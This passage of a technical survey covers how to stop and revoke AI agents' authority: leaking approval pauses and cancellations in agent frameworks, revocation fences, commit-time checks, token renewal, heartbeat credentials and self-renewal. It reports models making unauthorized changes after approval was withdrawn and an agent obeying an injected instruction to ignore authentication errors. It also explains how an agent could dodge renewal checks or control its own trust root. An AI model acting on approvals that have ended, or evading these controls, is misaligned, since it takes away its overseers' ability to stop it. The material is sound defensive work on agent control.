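| Approves and resumes | An earlier action runs a second time | The Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, but not the three others tested |
| Cancels the run | An action in progress finishes after the cancellation | All six, depending on how the tool runs |
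| Sets a time limit | An action finishes after the reported timeout | Both versions of LangGraph, and Microsoft Agent Framework |

The approval failure is the most serious because the operator believes she is still deciding. The framework pauses the branch that asked for approval, but a parallel branch in the same step keeps running. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find the limits of this failure. All 577 actions that ran in parallel within the paused step took effect during the pause, and none of the 694 that belonged to later steps or depended on the approval did. A faster answer from the operator would not have helped, because the parallel action finishes before the framework returns control and anyone can reply.

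Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that tend to produce parallel actions. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action that should have waited took effect during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek for none. The counts differ because some models issued parallel actions more often than others. Whenever a model did, the framework executed the action that should have waited.

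These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Khan chose the tasks to trigger the failure. On customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, the models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. But when he gave GPT-4o jobs with two natural parts, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs.

For a runaway agent, cancellation matters more than approval. In Python, three frameworks cleanly cancelled interruptible tools. But when a tool ran on a separate thread, as older code often does, its action went ahead even after the caller had seen the run cancelled. An engineer who presses cancel can't easily tell which kind of tool is running. Khan found the same behaviour in Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. A Temporal job that regularly reported back received the cancellation and stopped, while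 an otherwise identical job that didn't report back completed its action.

Khan also searched public issue trackers and found 13 reports of these failures from other developers, though none described an action taking effect during an approval pause. His remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every action has to pass through. It holds actions during a pause and refuses them after a rejection or cancellation. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked. The protection depends on every tool using SoundGate, because actions that bypass it are not checked.

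The protocols that connect agents to other services offer even weaker guarantees. *Airlock* (2026) lists their stop controls in a table. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Under A2A, which connects agents to each other, the other agent tries to cancel the work but doesn't guarantee success.

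According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a complete stop would require that no tool start and no new request go to the model after the program accepts the stop. The program would also have to withdraw open approval requests and stop any helper agents. Checking for a stop once per step adds little overhead, but a tool can start between checks, so checking before every tool call is safer. Even then, one of the paper's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause.

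### Establishing that an authority has ended

Actions an agent has started can still take effect after its token is revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang) gives an example in which two tasks, A and B, share a worker on a remote machine. Task A puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. Its controller then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the token and detects that the process has exited. But the queue had already accepted the message, so the worker can still pick it up and act on the reservation. Shutting down the worker would prevent that, but it would also stop task B, which has its own valid approval.

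Zhu and Wang call their goal root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant behind a piece of work. For the coding agent, that is the engineer's approval at noon. A root is quiescent when no service will accept another action that relies on it and every action accepted during the shutdown has been recorded. Work that relies on other people's approvals continues.

The shutdown begins with a step called a cut. A central ledger gives each grant a version number, or epoch, and the cut permanently retires the current one. From then on, the issuer refuses to renew, delegate or widen anything under the old epoch. The ledger also fixes the list of services the shutdown must cover and the messages already travelling between them.

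A cut doesn't stop the queued release, which got its authority earlier. Each service therefore installs a fence, a rule that checks each action as it is about to take effect and rejects it if it relies on the retired epoch. If the engineer makes the cut at 13:20 and the release is due to take effect at 13:24, the deployment service rejects it as long as the fence is installed by 13:23. If the fence isn't installed until 13:25, the release goes ahead, and the service has to issue a signed receipt showing that it accepted the release before the fence was installed.

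Messages between services need to be tracked separately, because two services can both correctly report that nothing is pending if the sender reports just before sending a message and the receiver reports just before it arrives. Zhu and Wang give every transfer its own identifier and require exactly one recorded outcome for each: the receiver accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired. A shared worker may continue only if a new decision moves its remaining work to another valid approval.

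A verifier then gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means all the evidence is present and nothing remains open. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something specific, such as a live job or an undelivered message. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because a service didn't answer. Waiting longer never changes either of the last two verdicts to "quiescent". The protocol accepts a credential's expiry as evidence only if the service has a trustworthy clock with a known margin of error and any work derived from the credential is also covered.

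Zhu and Wang tested the design on 17 cases of their own. In the most informative ones, a worker process had an action scheduled before anyone tried to stop it. In both runs with only a cancellation, the worker acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still went through. It also went through in the one run with a cut but no fence. With both a cut and a fence, the simulated service rejected the action, even after a restart and when a second process was working from data loaded before the cut. All 17 cases ended as the designers had specified, and a separately written checker rejected 44 logs that they had falsified.

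The test suite shows that the program follows its design and that the fence is what stops a late action. It can't show that the protocol works with real services, because the tests contacted none. The queue, the login service and the remote agents were labels in a local simulation, and the actions were inert records. The tests also didn't compare the protocol with revoking a token or ending a process, and Zhu and Wang assess those alternatives only by argument. In practice, the hardest condition to meet is probably getting every service to cooperate, because a single service that offers no fence and no way to query its unfinished work can keep the verdict at "indeterminate" permanently.

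*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on a real network of 16 cloud servers. A login server sent revocation notices to two receivers, each of which passed them on to four gateways guarding the agents' tools. The researchers then blocked the link between the second receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each notice, so the login server recorded a successful delivery. Of the 225 calls, 112 went to the four cut-off gateways, which carried out all of them using stored permissions. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds, and again when the team repeated the experiment on a second set of servers. When the link was working, the gateways carried out none of the calls.

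The share was about one half because the experiment cut off half the gateways, so it is not an estimate of how often such faults occur. The experiment does support short lifetimes as a backstop, since a gateway that checks expiry dates can reject an expired credential without being notified.

### Checking authority when the effect becomes permanent

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro focuses on what he calls the commit point, the last moment when a service can still stop an action. His rule, commit-time authorization, requires the service to check authority in the same indivisible operation that makes the effect permanent. If the service checks even slightly earlier, the owner can withdraw approval between the check and the commit.

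The check covers more than whether an approval exists. The approval must still be live and must name this exact action. The facts it rested on must still hold, any steps it depends on must be finished, and the route by which the request arrived must still be permitted. One justification has to meet all these conditions together. In logical notation, the rule is

∃ justification ∀ condition: the justification meets the condition

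and not the weaker

∀ condition ∃ justification: the justification meets the condition.

In Santos-Grueiro's example, a manager gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. A careless check could combine the live status of approval 3 with the version number of approval 4, and so allow a change to version 8 that no live approval covers.

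He collected 17 published security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with different arguments from those the user saw. In the other five, the approval survived a change that should have ended it. In one of these, which closely resembles the coding agent's release, OpenClaw queued an approved action, the owner tightened the policy, and the action ran anyway. The fix rechecks the policy when OpenClaw delivers the action to the machine that will run it, which still leaves a short interval before the action runs. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection shows that such failures happen in deployed products, but not how common they are.

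A further study tested whether the agents themselves would notice that an approval was no longer valid. Five models worked through 18 tasks with instructions that allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. The table shows the number of runs in which the model completed the task by making an unauthorized change.

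| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Could query the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused the remaining requests as possible cyber misuse. The results in the first column are partly due to the design, since the models had no way to discover the change in 22 of the 36 runs. But GPT also went ahead in 8 of the 14 runs where reading the records again would have revealed it. Status queries helped only the models that made them. GPT queried the status after the change in 34 runs and Sonnet in 12. Of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice, 12 happened because it had sent the write before the notice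 could reach it.

Notices are therefore useful, but an owner can always withdraw approval after the agent last looked. Santos-Grueiro tested this with agents that fixed bugs in real software and released the fixed code. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did two tasks twice, and in all 12 runs the owner revoked the approval for production without notice after the agent had read it. All 12 revoked releases went into production when the publishing service checked only that the code was in the expected state, but none did when it also checked the approval in the same operation as the write. In 11 of the runs with the approval check, the agent instead published to a test environment for which it had separate approval, as its instructions suggested, and in the other it stopped. The code always passed its tests, so a company that judged these agents by whether the software worked would have counted the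 unauthorized releases as successes.

The check is easiest when one service holds both the approval and the thing to be changed, because a single database transaction can cover both. If they belong to different services, the approval service can issue a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact action. The service making the change uses up the reservation as it writes. A reservation can remain valid after the approval is withdrawn, so it has a residual window of its own. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the write happens at most τ + 2ε seconds after issue. For a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, that is 11 seconds.

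Santos-Grueiro compared his implementation, CommitGate, with a simpler checker that used the same reservations. CommitGate added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the typical admission check, and less than one millisecond on average to the whole procedure, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds in total. That is about half of the 100 milliseconds the coding agent has for each call when it makes 10 a second. Reservations also work badly when many agents write to the same place. When 16 workers tried to change one record at once, only one in 16 attempts succeeded, because the first write changed the record's version and the other reservations were tied to the old one. A company might therefore use reservations for deployments and a check with less overhead for ordinary writes.

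### What the deployment service has to do

The deployment service has to store, with each job, the approval that the job came from, so that the agent's authority ends when the engineer withdraws it. When the worker reaches the job at 13:24, it can prepare the new version. Just before switching users over to that version, it checks the approval in the same operation as the switch. It finds that the engineer withdrew the approval at 13:02 and drops the job. An agent that still has its approval isn't affected, however many times its token has changed. A job that makes many changes over several hours, such as moving a large database, needs the check before each batch.

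If the worker can't reach the approval record, it should hold the job, because running it would restore the original gap. The service can also make each job expire by setting a latest starting time. With a limit of five minutes, the release queued at 13:14 would lapse at 13:19 even if the service had received no notice. On busy days, some legitimate releases will also lapse before they can start. A team can test the arrangement by queuing a harmless job, withdrawing its approval and checking whether it runs.

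None of these checks can undo effects from before the commit point. Zhu and Wang treat undoing an earlier effect as a separate task that needs its own authority. By then the agent has none, so someone else has to clean up. The engineer can reinstall the old version at 13:30 with her own credential. But if the new version sent customers the wrong invoices or showed them each other's records during those six minutes, reinstalling the old one won't recall the invoices or undo the disclosure.

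## What is checked when a credential comes up for renewal

Suppose the coding agent had begun damaging the repository at 12:50. The issuer renewed its token at 12:52:30 and again at 13:00, and the engineer first noticed the damage at 13:02. The issuer could have stopped the agent before then, but only by checking something the damage had changed. The agent's key, name and noon approval were all the same as before.

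### One renewal, step by step

At 13:00 the agent asks the issuer for another 15 minutes of the same access. The request includes proof of the agent's identity and a reference to the engineer's approval.

The issuer then gathers evidence. In this example, the company's task tracker lists the job as open, and the engineer's account is active. The repository's server reports that the agent has made 4,500 calls since its last renewal and deleted 300 files, after deleting almost none in its first 50 minutes.

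The issuer applies a policy to this evidence to decide whether to renew the token as requested, renew it with narrower permissions, refuse, or escalate the request to a person. Suppose the company's policy is that an agent that deletes more than 50 files between renewals loses write access until its owner confirms that she wants the deletions. When the agent exceeds that limit, the issuer gives it a read-only token and sends its owner a message.

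Narrowing permissions at renewal does not restrict the agent immediately unless the issuer also revokes the old token. The token issued at 12:52:30 still permits writes until 13:07:30, and the agent can keep presenting it instead of the new one, which leaves time for another 4,500 calls.

Subramanian and Sengupta combine the two steps in their holiday example. The user gives a coordinating agent a $5,000 budget, and the coordinator gives a flight-booking agent $1,500 of it, with permission to hold seats but not to pay for them. If the user changes the plan, the coordinator revokes the other agents' tokens and issues new ones with different limits. Once the user approves the plan, the coordinator replaces those tokens with ones that permit payment, for more exact amounts.

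The policy also needs a rule for missing evidence. If the repository's server doesn't answer at 13:00 and the issuer renews anyway, anyone who can block that server's reports can hide the deletions. If the issuer refuses, a fault in the reporting system will stop every agent when its token expires. A company could allow one renewal without the report and refuse the next, which extends a harmful agent's authority by at most 15 minutes.

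### Rotation and re-evaluation

Rotation replaces one credential with another, while re-evaluation means deciding again whether the principal should still have the authority. An issuer can easily rotate a credential without re-evaluating it, by checking that a refresh token is genuine and signing a new access token with a later expiry time. After 47 such renewals, the coding agent is still acting on the decision the engineer made at noon.

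Rotation alone helps against a copied access token (case a), but not against an agent that strays from its task (c) or keeps running after the task ends (d).

Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, in the documentation for its login service Entra, describes the refresh of a one-hour token as an opportunity to re-evaluate the user's access. Entra may refuse to renew the token if a policy no longer allows the access or an administrator has disabled the user's account. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* for Azure DevOps, a separate page about its code-hosting service, notes that as a result the service may take up to an hour to respond after an administrator deletes a user's account.

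In these examples the issuer acts on a decision somebody has already made. The engineer's refusal at 13:02 works the same way, and so does one option that Subramanian and Sengupta consider, in which tokens last five minutes and a refresh fails if the authority behind it has been revoked. To stop damage that nobody has noticed, the issuer needs evidence about what the agent is doing.

An operator can use two tests to find out which kind of renewal she has. She can close a harmless task and see whether the next renewal fails. Then she can leave a task open, have the agent do something clearly outside it, and see whether the issuer still renews the credential.

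### What the issuer can look at

| Input | Where the issuer gets it | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task still open | The task tracker | An agent that runs on after its job has ended (d) | Damage done during an open task |
| Owner still present | Account status, or a recent sign-in | An agent whose owner has left the company | An owner who is at work but not watching |
| Code unchanged | Attestation from the platform or hardware | An attacker who has replaced the program (b) | Prompt injection, which changes what the agent reads but not its code |
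| Recent behaviour | Logs from the services the agent calls | Unusual deletions, or calls from a new place (a, b, c) | Harm that looks like ordinary work |
| Budget left | A running total of calls, money or files changed | An agent stuck in a loop | Harm that costs little |

Logs from the repository's server are better evidence than the agent's own account of its work, because an agent that misbehaves can also misreport what it did. The owner's presence is hard to measure. An active account shows only that the engineer still works for the company, and she may have left the agent running while she is on holiday.

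Surapani and colleagues would rather make these decisions at every action. They want a system to check whose authority the agent is using, for what task, through which chain of delegation, against which service and under what constraints. The issuer can check most of this at renewal, but not which actions the agent will take in the next 15 minutes. A check at each call covers the specific action, but may cover only that one. Deleting a single file is normal work for a coding agent, so the 300 deletions look suspicious only when they are counted together. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such combined effects among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. Renewal is a convenient time to apply these limits, since the issuer can review 4,500 calls at once.

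### How long a misbehaving agent lasts

Suppose each renewal check has a probability p of refusing a misbehaving agent, and each check's result is independent of the others. The agent starts misbehaving just after a renewal and asks for each new token only as the old one expires. It certainly has the first token for its whole lifetime T. It gets a second with probability 1−p, a third with probability (1−p)², and so on. On average its authority lasts

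T + (1−p)T + (1−p)²T + … = T/p

With p = 0.05, the average is 5 hours for 15-minute tokens and 100 minutes for 5-minute ones. At 10 calls a second, the agent makes 180,000 calls with the longer tokens and 60,000 with the shorter ones. Shorter tokens help because the issuer checks more often. Actual times vary widely around the average. With 15-minute tokens, the agent has a 36 percent chance of passing its first 20 checks and lasting more than five hours.

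The coding agent normally renews halfway through each token's lifetime, so it faces twice as many checks as it would if it renewed at expiry. If an agent renews after a fraction f of the lifetime, the average becomes fT/p + (1−f)T, which is just over two and a half hours when f = 1/2. But an agent trying to avoid checks can wait until just before expiry, so T/p is the safer figure for planning.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, which is nearly true of random audits. If the issuer picks one renewal in twenty at random for a thorough audit of the agent's recent changes, and the audit always finds the damage, then p is 0.05 at each renewal.

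Now suppose that the issuer checks only the agent's code, and that 5 percent of the ways an agent can go wrong involve a change to that code. The first check catches those. In the other 95 percent of cases, the code is unchanged at every check, so the agent keeps its authority until the task ends. The table compares the two situations for an agent that misbehaves from the start of a six-hour task.

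| Average time until authority ends | 15-minute tokens | 5-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks, p = 0.05 | 3 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 38 minutes |
| The same evidence at every check | 5 hours 43 minutes | 5 hours 42 minutes |

The value in the first row is lower than T/p because the task ends after six hours in any case. In the second row, cutting the token lifetime to a third gains 30 seconds. A company in that position would do better to add a second kind of evidence than to shorten token lifetimes.

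More frequent checks also produce more wrong refusals. If each check has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing an honest agent, the six-hour task has a 38 percent chance of being interrupted with 15-minute tokens and a 76 percent chance with five-minute tokens. The issuer could send refused renewals to people for review, but 10,000 agents on 15-minute tokens would produce about 800 false alarms an hour.

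### Heartbeats

An issuer can renew credentials much more often if each renewal checks only one simple condition. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a scheme for agents that start other agents. In one example, a coding assistant starts 50 sub-agents to patch a company's software. When the assistant begins producing flawed patches, the operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents, which Deochake calls zombie agents, keep deploying the flawed code until their one-hour tokens expire. Under the proposed scheme, a sub-agent's credential works only while its parent keeps sending a regular signal, the heartbeat.

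The parent has a key pair that it uses only for heartbeats. When it creates a child, it issues a credential containing the child's name and a fingerprint of the heartbeat public key. The services the child will call keep a copy of this public key.

Time is divided into numbered epochs, each Δh seconds long. In every epoch, the parent signs a heartbeat, a message of about 168 bytes that contains the epoch number, and sends it to its children.

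When the child tries to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs that number together with its latest heartbeat, using its own private key, and returns the result with its credential.

The service works out the current epoch from its own clock and accepts the heartbeat only if

current epoch − heartbeat's epoch ≤ Wmax/Δh

where Wmax is the greatest age allowed. It then verifies the parent's signature, the fingerprint and the child's signature. None of this requires a network connection to the parent or to a central issuer.

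With Δh at 10 seconds and Wmax at 30, a heartbeat works during its own epoch and the three that follow. If the operator stops the parent just after it has sent a heartbeat, the child can continue for 40 seconds. If she stops it just before the next one is due, the child has 30. A service whose clock runs slow by ε seconds may accept the heartbeat for that much longer, so the residual window is at most

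Wmax + Δh + ε

Deochake measured 39.2 seconds in a test with these settings. Two of his stress tests, a three-level hierarchy and a group of 50 children, ran slightly over an 8-second bound, at 8.16 and 9.04 seconds. Delays in the test program could explain this, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

The main result, a 90-fold improvement, is the one-hour lifetime of a token divided by 40 seconds. The improvement over the coding agent's 15-minute token is 22.5-fold. If the company's task service acted as the agent's parent and the engineer stopped the heartbeats at 13:02, the agent would lose its access within 40 seconds, after at most 400 calls.

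### Tests with real agents

Deochake also tested the scheme with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They edited files, queried databases and ran commands in a closed test environment, with settings that gave a bound of 20 seconds. In one test, five workers kept making calls after he killed their parent. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The paper's chart leaves out those 48 calls and compares 175 with zero.

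In another test, a worker received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on. The model followed the instruction both with and without heartbeats. With only guardrails (filters on what the agent reads and writes), the worker made 20 calls after its authority had ended. With heartbeats, it tried 10 calls, and the services refused them all because it couldn't produce a fresh heartbeat.

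The largest test with real agents used 49, arranged in four levels: one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the root, all 48 others lost access within 16 seconds. The heartbeat checks made a set of typical tasks take 0.71 percent longer.

### False denials

A child that misses enough heartbeats loses its access, even if nobody has withdrawn that access. Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 epochs, with a 10-second heartbeat interval and a 30-second maximum age, and counted how many legitimate attempts failed.

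| Heartbeats lost | Legitimate attempts denied |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.39% |
| 30% | 1.24% |

At losses of 1 and 5 percent, no child missed more than three heartbeats in a row, and the scheme tolerates up to three. The denials at these loss levels probably came from children that hadn't yet received their first heartbeat, so the denial rate in steady running may be lower.

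The simulation assumes that each loss is independent, but real networks often fail for everyone at once. Deochake acknowledges that a whole group of legitimate agents would stop after 40 seconds without heartbeats. With 15-minute tokens, they would have at least seven and a half minutes before stopping.

Routing also affected the failure rate in a second simulation, in which agents passed heartbeats on to randomly chosen peers. When each agent had three peers, 10.8 percent of attempts failed regardless of the loss rate, because about 11 agents in 100 were never connected to the source. No attempts failed when each agent had five peers.

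A parent can also sign heartbeats in advance, which cut the denial rate at 10 percent loss from 0.15 to 0.01 percent. But a child that holds heartbeats for the next three epochs can use them after the parent has stopped. By the same calculation, its residual window grows from 40 seconds to 70.

### What a heartbeat leaves out

Deochake states that the scheme doesn't detect misbehaviour. The parent sends heartbeats automatically, and they show only that it is still running. Someone else has to notice the problem and shut the parent down, so the total exposure is the time until that happens plus the residual window. If the coding agent had gone wrong at 12:50, its heartbeats would have continued until the engineer stopped them at 13:02. In the T/p calculation, p is zero for a heartbeat that nobody withdraws, however often the parent sends it.

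The scheme also depends on the parent's heartbeat key. Deochake puts the key in secure hardware so that an attacker can't copy it, but an attacker who controls the parent's software can still use the hardware to sign more heartbeats, as in case (b).

Stopping one child while its siblings continue is less certain than stopping them all. The parent stops sending heartbeats to that child, but a heartbeat contains only the parent's key and the epoch, and nothing about the child, so the excluded child could use a sibling's copy. In a network where agents pass heartbeats to each other, it might receive one without asking.

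### Long tokens and pushed events

Microsoft lets some tokens last up to 28 hours and relies on messages to end them early. It had tried shorter tokens, which it now calls a "blunt object", and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risks.

Two standards, both finalized in 2025, describe how such messages work. The Shared Signals Framework (OpenID Foundation, 2025) defines event streams, which an issuer or other transmitter uses to send security news to the services that need it. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events. An event can report that a session has been revoked, that a fact stated in a token has changed, that a device no longer meets the rules, or that a user's risk level has moved between low, medium and high. The profile covers "human or robotic users".

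In Microsoft's version, a change such as revoked access triggers the renewal check before the token expires. For example, an administrator might revoke a user's access at 13:02. Entra then sends an event to the mail server. When the user's program next presents its token, the mail server refuses it and tells the program to get a new one. The program returns to Entra, which re-evaluates all its conditions and asks the user to sign in again.

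Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, prefers tokens that can be revoked between refreshes: "A short token you can only kill at refresh is the weaker deal." That is right when the relevant event exists, the service listens for it and the message arrives.

Those conditions are often not met. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on a security blog, reports a test of 740 Microsoft resources. Only 33 supported the mechanism, and 7 of those issued the extended tokens. The program requesting a token also chooses whether events can end it, so a thief with a stolen refresh token can ask for an ordinary access token, which lasts 60 to 90 minutes regardless of events.

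SharePoint and Teams usually refused a revoked token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to 5 minutes. All four services tested enforced network location rules immediately. Insinuator made only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so the times are rough. Microsoft warns that events can take up to 15 minutes to take effect, and changes to group membership and access policies up to a day.

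Programs get less protection than people. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* lists three revocation events: an administrator disables the program's account, an administrator deletes it, or Microsoft's monitoring rates it high risk. The mechanism works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the shared interface to Microsoft's cloud data. Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, announced support in Azure DevOps, but for user events such as a disabled account or a changed password.

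None of these events indicates that a task has ended. To stop the coding agent this way, the engineer would have to disable its account, which would also stop any other task running under it. The standard is more flexible because its event for a revoked session can apply to a single session.

### When messages are lost

All of these designs depend on messages. The agent loses access if a heartbeat doesn't arrive, but keeps it if a revocation event doesn't arrive.

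| | 15-minute token | Heartbeat, 40-second setting | 28-hour token with events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner withdraws authority, messages arrive | Ends within 15 minutes | Ends within 40 seconds | Usually ends within seconds or minutes |
| Owner withdraws authority, messages are lost | Ends within 15 minutes | Ends within 40 seconds | May last up to 28 hours |
| Authority still stands, messages are lost | Honest agent stops after 7.5 to 15 minutes | Honest agent stops within 40 seconds | Honest agent continues |

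At 10 calls a second, 28 hours allows just over a million calls. The cut-off gateways in Liu and colleagues' experiment failed in the same way.

The Shared Signals Framework allows some events to be lost. While a stream is paused, the transmitter should keep events and send them later, but it may drop some. The transmitter keeps no events while a stream is disabled. If the receiver has been inactive for too long, the transmitter may pause or disable the stream, but has to announce this first.

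Revocations are rare, so a receiver can't easily tell a broken stream from a quiet one. The framework therefore lets it request a verification event, a test message that confirms the stream is working. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft from July, requires both sides to support these tests. It doesn't specify how often a receiver should run them, or what it should do with existing tokens if a test fails.

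A company could fill that gap by treating the verification event as a heartbeat for the stream. The repository's server might request one every minute and, after three failures, accept only tokens issued in the last 15 minutes. Agents would then have to renew, and the issuer would refuse any whose authority had ended. If the issuer were down too, every agent would stop within about 15 minutes, as with short-lived tokens. When the stream recovered, the server would have to keep this rule until every older token had been replaced, because the transmitter might have dropped a revocation during the outage.

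If a single event were lost from an otherwise working stream, the loss would still go unnoticed until the token expired. Insinuator therefore advises Microsoft's customers to set an explicit sign-in frequency, which reduces the lifetime of these tokens from 28 hours back to between 60 and 90 minutes.

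## Self-renewal and the need for an outside trust root

Self-renewal is renewal that requires only what the principal already holds or controls. In the simplest case, the principal can pass the renewal check with just its current credential. The issuer can then run that check every few minutes and still never stop the principal, so shortening the credential's lifetime does not prevent self-renewal.

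### Why T doesn't matter to a holder that can renew itself

Suppose each credential lasts T seconds from when it is issued, and the issuer only requires that whoever requests credential n+1 present credential n before it expires. The holder renews after a fraction f of each lifetime, with f between 0 and 1.

The holder has credential 1 to begin with. If it has credential n, it can present it after fT seconds, while (1−f)T seconds still remain, and the issuer's rule gives it credential n+1. By induction, the holder gets every credential in the series. Credential n starts at

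tₙ = t₁ + (n−1)fT

so a new credential starts every fT seconds and lasts for T seconds, which is longer. There is never a gap, and the holder has a valid credential at every moment after t₁.

A token's lifetime affects only how often the holder has to renew it. With 15-minute tokens renewed at half their life, the coding agent could keep its authority for a year by renewing about 70,000 times. With one-second tokens, it would need about 63 million renewals, or two a second.

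The proof assumes that the holder stays active, that the issuer answers in time, and that the credential alone is enough for renewal. A containment scheme has to break the last assumption. If renewal also depends on a fact or decision that the holder can't supply, the step from n to n+1 can fail.

A short lifetime still ends credentials that nobody renews. If the agent crashes, or leaves a copy of its token in a log file or a backup, that token stops working within 15 minutes. But a thief who finds a self-renewing credential before it expires becomes an active holder, and the proof then applies to the thief. The lifetime limits only how long the thief has to find the copy. If a token issued at 13:00 ends up in a log, someone who reads the log at 13:10 can renew the token and keep access indefinitely, while someone who reads it at 13:20 finds an expired token.

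Microsoft once ran a service with this rule by mistake. In 2023 an espionage group based in China, which Microsoft then called Storm-0558 and now calls Antique Typhoon, read Microsoft customers' email. According to Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), the group could get new access tokens from part of the Outlook web service by presenting one that the same service had issued earlier. Microsoft fixed the flaw by making the service accept only tokens from Microsoft's login systems rather than its own.

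### Four tests for "outside"

A trust root is the key, service or person that a credential's validity ultimately depends on. Renewal can contain a principal only if the root is outside that principal's control, which means the principal must not control the signing key, the evidence, the policy or the clock.

| The principal must not control | What it could do otherwise | How the coding agent might gain control |
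|---|---|---|
| The signing key | Write its own credentials with any end date | The issuer keeps its key on a machine the agent can read |
| The evidence | Appear fit for renewal every time | The agent can reopen its own job in the task tracker |
| The policy | Change the conditions for renewal | The policy is a file in the repository the agent writes to |
| The clock | Make an expired credential look current | The verifier runs on the agent's machine and uses that machine's time |

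An agent can renew its own credentials if the issuer fails even one test. Suppose an issuer has a well-guarded key, a fixed policy and an accurate clock, but renews for anyone who presents a genuine refresh token. It fails the evidence test because the refresh token is the only evidence and the agent holds it. A key held in hardware has the same weakness if it is the only evidence, since the agent can use the key without being able to copy it. A heartbeat from the agent's parent passes the evidence test, as long as the agent can't sign one itself.

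An engineer can test the limits by using the agent's own credential to try to reopen a closed job, edit the renewal policy, read the issuer's key and change the verifier's clock. If any attempt succeeds, the agent could do the same. Reviewing a list of permissions is less reliable, because permission to change one thing often gives control of another.

Passing all four tests means only that the issuer can refuse a renewal. An issuer that is fully independent of the agent but approves every request still lets the agent continue indefinitely.

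### Refresh tokens and the theft that rotation misses

In OAuth, the proof applies to the refresh token. If that token stays valid after the agent exchanges it for a new access token, anyone with a copy can make the same exchange.

Lodderstedt and colleagues require the issuer to assess the risk before deciding whether to give a client a refresh token at all. If the issuer grants one, the token must cover only the actions and servers that the resource owner agreed to. A confidential client can keep a secret that identifies it, and OAuth already required that no other party be able to use its refresh tokens. A public client, such as a program running in a browser, can't keep such a secret, so Lodderstedt and colleagues require the issuer to either bind its refresh token to a key or rotate it.

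Under rotation, each refresh token can be used only once. Suppose the agent renews at 13:00 and receives a refresh token called R2. A thief copies R2 at 13:03 and uses it at 13:05. The issuer cancels R2 and gives the thief R3, along with an access token that lasts until 13:20. At 13:07:30 the agent presents R2. The issuer's record links R2 to R3, which shows that two parties have used the same token but not which of them is the thief. The issuer therefore cancels R3. Both lose the ability to renew, and the agent has to get a new approval from the engineer.

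The thief's access token still works until 13:20, unless the repository's server is notified of the theft some other way. In the worst case, the thief makes the exchange just before the agent does and gets an access token that lasts until almost 13:22:30. The thief's access therefore ends at most (1+f)T after the issuer created R2, which is 22.5 minutes here. If the agent uses R2 first, the thief's attempt to use the cancelled token sets off the same alarm.

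A lost reply can also trigger it. If the issuer sends R3 and the network drops the message, the agent still has only R2 and will try it again. Some issuers therefore accept the previous token for a few seconds, but a thief who has stolen that token can also use it during that time.

Detection works only if the thief and the legitimate client both use the same refresh token. The coding agent renews for the last time at 17:52:30 and finishes at 18:00, with an unused refresh token still in memory. If a thief copies that token and waits until the agent has finished before using it, the agent will never use the same token, so the theft won't be detected. To the issuer, the thief's requests look like one client renewing on schedule, and each renewal returns another refresh token.

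The other rules don't reliably cover this case. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, but a thief who renews every few minutes keeps the token in use. They also let issuers revoke refresh tokens after a password change or a logout, but the end of an agent's task involves neither. The issuer could solve this by revoking the refresh token when the task tracker closes the job. Leaving this to the agent would be less safe, because an agent that crashes can't revoke its token.

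Nor does the alarm go off when the agent itself goes wrong (case c), because nobody else is using its refresh token.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

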